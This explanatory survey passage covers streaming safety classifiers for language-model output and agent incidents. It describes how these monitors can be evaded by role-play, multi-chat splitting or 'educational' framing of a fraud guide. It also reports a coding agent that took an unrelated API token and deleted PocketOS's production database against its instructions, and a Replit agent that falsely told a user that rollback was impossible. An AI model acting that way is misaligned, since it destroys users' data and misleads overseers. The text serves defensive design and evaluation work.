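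Some detectors track how risk develops over time. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that during jailbreaks the writing model's activations gradually move towards regions associated with high risk. *AERIC* (2026) applies activation monitoring to implicit harm in dialogue. PGuard's memory similarly helps it track risk within an answer, but Lin and colleagues have not tested it against attackers who adapt over several turns, and they think elaborate role-play or fiction might get past it. If the user asks about the headache in one chat and the cold in another, neither answer contains the combination, so even perfect token labelling would mark both as safe.

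## SentGuard and StreamGuard: checking whole sentences and predicting what comes next

A single token often carries too little meaning to judge. "Overdose" can belong to a warning or an instruction, and the cold remedy looks harmless without the earlier advice. To address this, SentGuard (June 2026) waits for the end of a sentence before judging it. StreamGuard (April 2026) also addresses it but still scores every token, using the score to estimate how the answer is likely to continue.

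### SentGuard: holding back one sentence

SentGuard is a language model with 4 billion parameters that checks text before the user sees it. A buffer collects tokens until a punctuation mark completes a sentence. SentGuard then reads the user's question and the whole answer so far, while the writing model keeps adding tokens to the buffer. The service shows the sentence if the verdict is "safe", and withholds it and everything after it if the verdict is "unsafe". If the verdict is "uncertain", the operator can choose whether to stop the answer or keep watching. Yu and colleagues counted "uncertain" as a stop in their streaming tests.

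SentGuard's "sentences" are often only parts of sentences, because the program also cuts at commas. The average piece in its tests has only ten tokens. The threat about the canal bridge would reach SentGuard in three pieces. SentGuard rereads the earlier text at each check, so it could still recognise the threat at "so wait by the canal bridge" and withhold that piece, but the woman's routine would already be on the screen. The program makes no exception for decimals, so it would cut "2.5 mg" after "2.". A list without punctuation would stay in the buffer until the next punctuation mark.

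The added delay is small. At 50 tokens a second, the first piece appears after about 0.24 seconds, including the check.

### Training on unfinished answers

To train SentGuard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 8,900 full conversations and 52,600 prefixes cut from them. Some conversations come from the Aegis 2.0 safety dataset. For the others, the researchers generated potentially harmful questions and had language models answer them both safely and unsafely. Each label contains a verdict, a risk level and, for unsafe text, one or more of eight harm categories.

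Most of the prefixes the program takes from a harmful answer end close to the point where it turns harmful. If an answer has ten pieces and the fifth is the first harmful one, the program takes the first four pieces and one shorter prefix as safe examples. Its unsafe examples are the prefixes that end at pieces five, six and seven, and the full answer. From a safe answer, it takes one early prefix and the full text.

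SentGuard is trained first on full conversations and then on a mixture of full conversations and prefixes. Adding the prefixes raised the share of harmful answers it flagged within two pieces from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardTest, a public test set.

Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two pieces, compared with 69.6% for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which judges every token. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless answers (7.4% against 9.3%). Most of the lead in detection came from WildGuardTest and StreamSafe's test set, which Yu and colleagues built the same way as SentGuard's training data. On the other three sets, the lead was 2.6 to 6.9 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-Stream had slightly fewer false alarms on two of the five sets.

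### StreamGuard: scoring the likely endings

SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI company, describes StreamGuard in *Predict, Don't React*. StreamGuard scores a partial answer by estimating how harmful the finished answer will be, averaged over its possible continuations.

The training targets come from sampling. For each chosen prefix, four language models (two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) write four continuations each. A safety model, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers, then gives each of the 16 completed answers a score between 0 and 1. The target for the prefix is the average:

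v = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16.

For the opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", the target is 0.875 if 14 of the continuations score 1 and two score 0, even though the opening itself contains nothing dangerous. Under Qwen3Guard-Stream's labelling, those words would still count as safe. Anthropic's first output classifier also learned to predict the ending, but from only one ending per training answer.

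Sampling 16 continuations at every token would take a lot of computation, so for long answers StreamGuard samples from most of the early tokens and fewer of the later ones. At the last token, the target is the answer's actual label. The targets are attached to stretches of text rather than token positions, so developers can reuse them for models that tokenize text differently. A small Gemma model trained on targets prepared for Llama missed only 3.5% of harmful answers in the timing test.

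That test uses the same 813 harmful answers as Qwen3Guard-Stream's test. A stop counts as on time if it comes by the end of the sentence in which the answer turns harmful. The 8B version of StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream at its strict setting. StreamGuard missed 4.9% entirely (about 40 answers), compared with 7.9% (about 64) for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Each score took 9.5 milliseconds, about half the 20 milliseconds that a model writing 50 tokens a second needs for one token.

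### Why a forecast stops harmless answers

StreamGuard stops an answer when two scores in a row exceed 0.5. If 60% of the likely endings are harmful, StreamGuard will stop the answer even with a perfect forecast, though four times in ten the answer would have turned out harmless. More training can't remove this error, because the words that determine whether the answer is harmful haven't been generated yet.

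The SB Intuitions team tested the trade-off between timely stops and false alarms by varying how it reduced the 16 scores to one target. Using the highest score makes a prefix look dangerous if even one continuation is harmful, while using the lowest requires every continuation to be harmful. The last column shows false alarms on harmless answers from XSTest, the set of alarming-sounding questions.

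| Target | Stopped on time | Missed | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the 16 scores | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest of the 16 scores | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

At the average setting, StreamGuard had nearly the same false-alarm rate as Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4.5% against 4.6%. StreamGuard's smaller 3B version had a higher rate than the 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, 6.0% against 4.9%.

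The forecast also depends on which models wrote the continuations. When only the small Llama model wrote them, StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful answers on time, compared with 85.9% when only the small Qwen model wrote them. The model that StreamGuard eventually protects may not resemble either one. If that model nearly always turns a risky opening into a refusal or a warning, a guard trained on continuations from more compliant models will stop many answers that would have ended harmlessly.

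### FreoStream: a second opinion on flagged words

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) forecasts what comes next only after a token-level guard, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, flags a token. A second copy of the guard, with an add-on trained for reasoning, then writes a short summary of the probable continuation. It reasons about the answer so far and the summary together and gives its own verdict. The service stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe", so an answer that mentions "how to overdose" while explaining how to prevent it could continue.

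To train the add-on, the researchers had GPT-4o write the summaries from the prefix alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each summary with the text that actually followed, and the researchers discarded poor matches.

With GPT-4o as the writing model, the original guard blocked 28.4% of answers to sensitive but harmless questions, and FreoStream blocked 7.2%. Successful jailbreaks fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. Wang and colleagues had also retrained the token-level guard, which blocked 28.7% of the harmless answers and let 12.0% of jailbreaks succeed when used without the reasoning step. The retraining therefore explains the drop in jailbreaks, while the reasoning step removed about three-quarters of the false alarms and let slightly more jailbreaks through.

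In one of their examples, a user asks for a step-by-step guide to a hypothetical fraud and says it is for educational purposes. The token-level guard flags the answer, and the reasoning step clears it because of that framing. That may be the right decision, but a fraudster could phrase the request the same way.

The writing model also keeps producing text during the second judgement, which can use up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the verdict takes one second, 50 more tokens will have appeared. Wang and colleagues measured the total running time but not how much harmful text was released while the second model was reasoning.

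### How a guard can pass without reading the answer

The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 learned to judge the prompt rather than the answer, because nearly every harmful answer in its training data was harmful from the first token. In November 2026, Lenin and colleagues argued that typical datasets share this flaw, so a guard can score well on them from the prompt alone. They measured the flaw only in their own training data.

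Other evidence suggests that the test sets have a similar problem. The first sentence is the harmful one in 91% of the 813 answers used to time StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream. Every answer in that set is harmful, so a guard that flagged all of them at the second token would always be on time. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, most unsafe answers in existing datasets also turn harmful near the start.

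Lenin and colleagues tested for the shortcut with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 correctly flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged only the safe one. If it had been classifying the answers by their content and making ordinary mistakes, it should sometimes have flagged only the safe one. On the harmful answers it flagged, the first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

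That early alarm would score well in many tests. Yu and colleagues count pieces from the start of the answer, so SentGuard gets full credit for a flag in the first piece even if the harm comes in the fifth. StreamGuard's test also counts any flag before the harmful sentence as on time. Fang and colleagues, however, treated flagging this early as a fault in SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream.

### Training with twins

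To make HaloGuard 2.0 read the answer, Lenin and colleagues generated 106,043 more training answers. Each safe answer is paired with a harmful one that has the same prompt and similar length and vocabulary. About half of the harmful answers begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. The researchers generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. They labeled the tokens before that point safe and the rest unsafe, and gave tokens within 16 places of it three times the usual weight in training.

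Two failed attempts show why the twins have to match so closely. In the first, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful twins. False alarms halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began classifying whole topics as safe. In the second, different models wrote the safe and harmful twins. The guard then classified 88% of the test pairs correctly, but its average F1 on six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think it had partly learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

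In the final version, average F1 on the six public test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The researchers kept copies of the test answers out of the training data, but some of this gain may still be specific to these tests, because they had collected the first version's mistakes on the same six sets and generated new training answers to correct each kind of mistake.

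Higher F1 also came with worse timing. The released guard averages the weights of the first version with those of a version trained further on the twins. In an earlier round of the work, the further-trained version alone caught 72.6% of the harm that began partway through an answer, while the average caught 47.6%. But the average had the higher F1 on the public test sets, at 81.0 compared with 76.3. Lenin and colleagues suggest giving the further-trained version more weight where early detection matters more than F1.

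Ant Group's researchers found a similar gap between scores for whole answers and scores for individual tokens. Their test set, SingStreamBench, includes refusals of harmful requests, safe openings that continue safely, and harmful answers that follow a disclaimer or several harmless replies. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, at its strict setting, had a whole-answer AUROC of 0.993 on FineHarm and 0.962 on SingStreamBench. Its token AUROC fell further, from 0.955 to 0.868. Ant Group's own detector had a token AUROC of 0.960 on SingStreamBench, but the same team built the detector and the test.

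### What a fair test has to measure

A fair test needs labels for where the harm begins, and many answers in which it begins late. It also needs harmless answers to the same prompts. Suppose a harmful answer has 300 harmless tokens followed by 100 harmful ones, and a harmless answer to the same prompt has 400 tokens. Guard A checks only the prompt and stops both answers before the first word. Guard B checks the answers as they appear and stops the harmful one ten tokens after the harm begins.

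| Measure | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer flagged | Yes | Yes |
| Text written before the flag | 0 tokens | 310 tokens |
| Exposure | 0 tokens | 10 tokens |
| Harmless twin stopped | Yes | No |
| Harmless text delivered | 0 of 700 tokens | 700 of 700 tokens |

Guard A does at least as well on the first three measures, but it would be useless in a product. Only the twin and the count of delivered text show the problem.

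Exposure also needs an exact definition. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) counts only the harmful frames that reached the viewer. Counting every frame released after the harmful content began would have raised its figures for unguarded video by 15.7%. The difference could be larger for text that becomes harmless again, such as the FineHarm answer that explains how to break into an email account and then gives a breakfast recipe. The reported results for SentGuard, StreamGuard, FreoStream and HaloGuard 2.0 don't include exposure in tokens, so they can't show how much harmful text a user would have read.

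For harmless answers, a test should record how many the guard stops and how much of each one the user receives, since stopping at the first word is worse for the user than stopping at the last. The test also needs a large sample. The video study used 225 harmless streams, so one wrongly stopped stream gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.08% to 2.5%. XSTest has about 370 harmless answers, which is enough to tell a 4% rate from a 15% rate but far too few to check whether a guard is near the 0.05% refusal rate Anthropic measured on live traffic.

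Delay should measure how long one user's text waits. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it checks 64 answers at once, but that figure is the time for one step divided by the 64 answers that share it. Each user's token waits for the whole step, which takes 23.7 milliseconds. A model writing 50 tokens a second produces a new token every 20 milliseconds, so the guard would fall behind unless it processed several waiting tokens in one step. By the time the model finished a 1,000-token answer, the guard would have scored only about 840 of its tokens.

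## The PocketOS deletion: when an agent's action can be undone

When a check on an agent comes too late, the harm depends on whether anyone can reverse what the agent did. In one case, a coding agent deleted the production database that customers of PocketOS relied on. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

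The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on servers run by Railway, a hosting company. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, but neither Railway nor Anthropic owns Cursor.

### What the founder and the host report

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It looked for an API token, a string that authorises requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it then sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request with the ID of a storage volume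 that held the production data. Crane puts the time at nine seconds but doesn't say when that period starts or ends.

Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and the token but disagrees with Crane about what tokens can do. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Crane's token covered the whole account but that narrower ones existed, including some for a single project or environment. He concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. None of the ordinary tokens he lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, so Crane could not have made exactly the token he needed. But if the token had been limited to staging, Railway should have rejected the production deletion.

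Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the request also deleted the backups' entries, which made the backups look unavailable on the customer's page. Railway keeps separate off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, but Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for PocketOS.

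Crane announced on the Sunday that the data had been recovered, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane wrote his long post before the recovery, so reports based on it alone describe a permanent loss that did not happen. The recovery could not undo the disruption on Saturday, when rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent that day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

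PocketOS could not have restored the data by itself, so the deletion does not meet one of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact reversal. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer reported sending the same request by hand and deleting the wrong volume (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

Crane also published the agent's reply when he asked why it had deleted the volume, which he calls its confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for an action whatever led to it. It is better evidence that the agent had instructions against destructive commands and that they did not stop it. Crane says the rules it quoted match Cursor's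 documented instructions and his own project's.

### Where a check could have acted

| Step | What happened | What could have prevented or limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The credential fails in staging | The agent tries to fix it alone | An instruction to stop and ask |
| The agent searches for a token | It reads an unrelated file | A sandbox without access to that file |
| It uses the token | The token covers the whole account | A token limited to staging |
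| It issues the command | The command runs | A gate on the tool call |
| Railway receives the request | It deletes the volume at once | A delay before the deletion takes effect |
| The deletion reaches the backups | They disappear from the customer's page | Backups that the token cannot delete |

Only the first of these depends on the model following an instruction. At the fourth, the command contained the word "volumeDelete", so even a simple pattern matcher could have paused it for approval by a person or another model. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so an approver who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have accepted it. Railway was better placed to check, because it knew which volume was in production.

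A delay would probably have been enough. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before carrying out the same deletion, and Crane contacted the company within ten minutes. The agent bypassed that delay by using the API, where deletion was immediate.

### Two other deletions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database despite an instruction to change nothing. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion.

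The September 2026 case rests on one person's report, a now-deleted Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays the developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was clearing out a test copy in which 614 folders were pointers to the live files, and it followed them. The deletion also destroyed the saved file contents in Git, the version-control system developers use to recover earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the data to restore them.

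### GoEX: undo and damage confinement

Two years before the PocketOS deletion, *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed designing for such mistakes. It argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so the agent should act first and a person should review the outcome. This applies background scanning to actions, and it is safe only if the person can reverse a bad outcome or knows in advance how bad it can get. The paper's open-source program for running a model's actions, also called GoEX, therefore offers undo where possible and "damage confinement" elsewhere.

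GoEX has two kinds of undo for databases. In the first, a language model writes a reverse operation for each action, such as deleting a row that the agent added. GoEX tests both operations on a small imitation of the database before the user decides whether to keep the change. Other users can continue working, but a wrong reverse operation may pass the test because the model also writes the test. In the second, GoEX leaves the database transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it. The database guarantees the undo, but performance is worse. GoEX offers the same choice for files and uses Git to store the earlier versions.

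Damage confinement limits what the agent can reach. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it. GoEX searches the user's request for the name of a service and supplies only that service's credentials, so a request to send a Slack message does not give the agent access to a bank account. GoEX also runs the action in a container, a kind of sandbox, with only the files the action needs. At PocketOS, such a container could have kept the agent from reaching the token.

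Patil and colleagues recognise that people can unsend an email only for a short time. They are less careful about Slack, where they count deleting a sent message as undoing it, although the recipient may already have read it. They also give no figures for how often their undo works. Such figures were still rare two years later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found rollback in 27 of 435 works and no measurements of recovery.

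### Snapshots

A snapshot records the state of files, and sometimes of running programs, so that a user or agent can return to it. The simplest method is to copy everything. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a sandbox that copied a 250-megabyte project and rolled back all 20 failures its developers induced. Even if rollback failed 14% of the time, 20 successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20. Copying lengthened a software installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39%, though the paper reports 14.5%.

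Newer systems save time by recording only what has changed. In *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the snapshot and the live files share unchanged data, and the file system stores a separate version only when a program writes something new. Planarian does the same for the memory of running programs. It freezes the sandbox between tool calls and takes the snapshot while the language model is generating its next output, so the agent seldom has to wait. On nine system-administration tasks, a snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the total time, compared with 20% for full copies. On 16 software-configuration tasks, the figures were under 3% and 59%. Guo and colleagues did not measure what share of mistakes a rollback could repair.

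*ToolSched* (2026), a system for running many agents on one computer, takes a snapshot before every command and rolls back when the computer is overloaded. Over 1,946 commands, snapshots took 54 milliseconds on average, though the slowest took almost 30 seconds. The system rolled back nine times, and recovery took 1.7 seconds on average.

A rollback can repair the files without removing the cause of the mistake. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Planarian tries to prevent an agent from repeating its mistake by keeping its conversation after a rollback and adding a note on which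 state is now current and what went wrong.

Restoring an agent can also cause new damage. If an agent makes a payment and is then restored to an earlier point, it has no record of having paid and may send the request again. Payment services normally recognise a repeated request by an identifier called an idempotency key. But a language model may word the request slightly differently the second time, and the payment service may treat it as a new payment. Wang and colleagues cite a security study that produced a double payment through such a rollback.

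### Delayed deletion and staged changes

With delayed deletion, the service hides the item and schedules its removal, and the owner can cancel until the deadline. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay on dashboard deletions to deletions made through its API and to backups.

This protects the volume but not the data inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a customer reports losing bookings and financial records through a command to the database itself, and asks for the recovery that PocketOS received. According to the answer pinned as the solution, Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume, but this volume was intact and its database had carried out a valid command. An agent with a database password can therefore do as much damage as the one at PocketOS without triggering the 48-hour delay.

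Railway's dashboard stages proposed changes to a project. It collects them, shows the user the differences, and applies them only when the user presses "deploy". *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar outbox for agents, which holds each email or other outgoing request until the system has checked it together with the rest of the task. If the check fails, Cordon cancels whatever is still waiting.

An outbox holds back actions the way buffering holds back text, and it has a similar drawback. The agent can't use a reply to an email that hasn't been sent yet, so a task that depends on the reply has to stop there. Cordon also can't take back an action after releasing it.

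### Compensating actions

Many services offer neither snapshots nor delays to outside users, so a system has to reverse a change with a second request. Planarian does this for databases. When an agent asks to change rows, Planarian saves the old values, makes the change, and records which rows it affected, all as one transaction. To roll back, it works from the most recent change to the oldest, restoring old values and deleting any added rows. It rejects any request that it could not reverse.

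Managing local files and the remote database together added 3% to the total time on 50 database tasks. Each database request took 1.3 times as long, but requests were a small part of the work. The method assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a customer corrected a phone number after the agent changed it, restoring the old value would erase the correction.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with an outbox. Developers declare whether each tool's effects are reversible. Atomix carries out reversible actions at once and compensates for them if the task fails, but holds irreversible ones until the task is ready to finish.

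In simulated customer-service tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a lost reply, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without duplicates or leftover changes. Six of the alternatives, including compensation alone, completed 0% to 7%. The simpler method of restoring a checkpoint and replaying the calls did about as well as Atomix on this test, completing 16 of 30.

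The difference appeared with emails. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which the task failed or lost its justification and the email should not have gone out:

| Method | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Compensation after sending | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix, email held until the end | 0 |
| Atomix, email wrongly labelled reversible | 300 |

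Two other methods that held the email back also sent none, so the result supports holding emails back in general more than it supports Atomix in particular. In another 500 trials where the email should have gone out, all the methods delivered it every time.

The last row shows how much depends on how a tool is labeled. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets tools carry annotations about their effects. But *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists the guarantees a tool must offer to prevent eight kinds of failure, and finds that the standard annotations express none of them in full, so for now developers have to classify each tool by hand.

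### Backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach

All of these designs fail if the agent can delete the recovery data along with the original. That reportedly happened to the Git data in September 2026, and for two days it seemed to have happened at PocketOS. Crane argues that real backups need a different "blast radius" from the original, so that no single mistake can destroy both copies.

Copies kept in another building are still at risk if the same token can delete them. A safer arrangement lets the agent's token create backups but not delete them or shorten how long the service keeps them. A separate account controls deletion, and its credentials are never on the agent's machine, so the old copies survive even if the agent finds every token in the files it can read.

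Railway now steers agents towards a connection that leaves no token on the user's disk. The user picks the projects the agent may reach, and the tokens expire quickly. This limits what an agent can damage, but an agent allowed to manage the production project could still damage it, so the backups need their own protection.

### A file, a card and a secret

Suppose a car-rental firm asks an agent to raise the daily rate in a price file to $80, charge a customer a $200 deposit, and email them the pickup instructions. The agent types $8, charges the wrong customer's card, and pastes the booking system's password into the email.

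| | Wrong price in the file | Wrong card charged | Password sent by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Restores the old file exactly | Restores the firm's records but not the bank's | Cannot remove the email from the recipient's inbox |
| Delay or staging | Someone can cancel before the price takes effect | Someone can cancel before the charge | Someone can cancel before sending |
| Compensating action | Write the old price back | Refund the $200 | Change the password |
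| Limited credentials | The agent cannot delete the old version | The agent can charge only small amounts | The agent cannot read the password |

Only the file can return to its exact earlier state, and only if nobody has used the wrong price. If a customer has already booked a car at $8 a day, restoring the file does not cancel the booking.

The refund returns the money but does not undo everything the charge caused. If the charge used up the customer's credit limit and made another payment fail, the refund does not fix that. Restoring the agent to a point before the charge would make things worse if the agent then charged the card again.

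Changing the password is the best response to the email, and it works if the firm does it before anyone uses the old one. It cannot take back customer records that someone has already copied. If the secret were a medical diagnosis instead, the firm could not change it.

Atomix would hold the email while the agent edited the file and charged the card. If the charge failed, Atomix would restore the old price and discard the email. But here every step succeeds, so Atomix would send the email with the password in it. Holding the email leaves time to check its contents, but the developer has to add a check that can recognise the password.

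### When someone notices too late

Even the price file can be recovered only while a good copy exists. Railway's *Backups* lists three schedules: daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If the agent changes the price on 1 June and the firm has only daily backups, the last copy with the right price expires by about 6 June. A bookkeeper who spots the error on 10 June will find the wrong price in every remaining backup.

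With weekly backups, a good copy would still exist, but it would be at least nine days old. Restoring the whole volume would erase every booking made since that backup, so the firm would have to extract the one file. Small errors are the most likely to go unnoticed until the good backups are gone. An empty database is obvious within minutes, but the firm may not notice a wrong price until someone does the accounts.

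Delayed deletion has the same weakness on a shorter timescale. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed at once, but a company that closed for the weekend would not have found out until Monday morning, after the deletion had become final.

Longer retention takes more storage. ToolSched's snapshots averaged 599 megabytes, so keeping all 1,946 of them as separate copies would take about 1.2 terabytes. Storing only the changes reduces that considerably, but an operator still has to decide when to permanently delete the old state.

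## Permission prompts: how often people catch a dangerous command

An agent can show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or reject a command before it runs. A prompt could have saved the PocketOS database, but only if someone had read it and rejected the command. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people catch dangerous commands at these prompts.

### One dangerous command per session

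Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place, on the same commands.

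The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed. Both therefore caught 137, and neither caught the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
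| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Suppose a person makes the final decision on every command the classifier flags. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would approve 800 of the 937 flagged commands and stop only 137. People might take a classifier's warning more seriously than an ordinary prompt, but the experiment did not test that.

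The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Testers who click through quickly may also see more prompts, which could explain part of the drop. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

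### Does the figure hold outside the test?

With 1,053 testers, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way. It is less certain that the testers behaved like developers at work, since they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. In an unfamiliar project, they could not recognise the name of the production database, as a developer at the company might. But knowing they were being evaluated probably made them more careful.

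The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode interrupts harmless work. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the experiment in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on that article, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

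Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

People did much better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required.

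Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among possibly dozens of routine ones. Yan's actions were also milder, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. Yan's participants were best at spotting obvious intrusions. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, while 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

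### What users do with prompts at work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

According to Anthropic, users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude proposes for a task. People clearly read some of what an agent shows them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous step.

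The rules that users write to avoid prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

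Developers reported similar habits in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. In the survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so people who were careful with code were not much more careful with commands. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and see more prompts.

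*Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval to habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and warns against reading it as growing trust. A tool that learned from past clicks what to approve automatically could therefore start approving the kinds of commands that people had accepted only because they were tired.

### Fewer prompts, but not more careful ones

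Showing people fewer prompts, so that they have time to read each one, may not be enough. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and asked the participants about the other ten, including all seven that exceeded the task. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the people who had to decide on all 18 actions.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that reached them. Overall, they blocked about 40% of excessive actions. Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Neither group's results show that fewer prompts made people more careful.

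To reduce the number of prompts, someone must also decide which ones to drop. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set it to "Needs approval".

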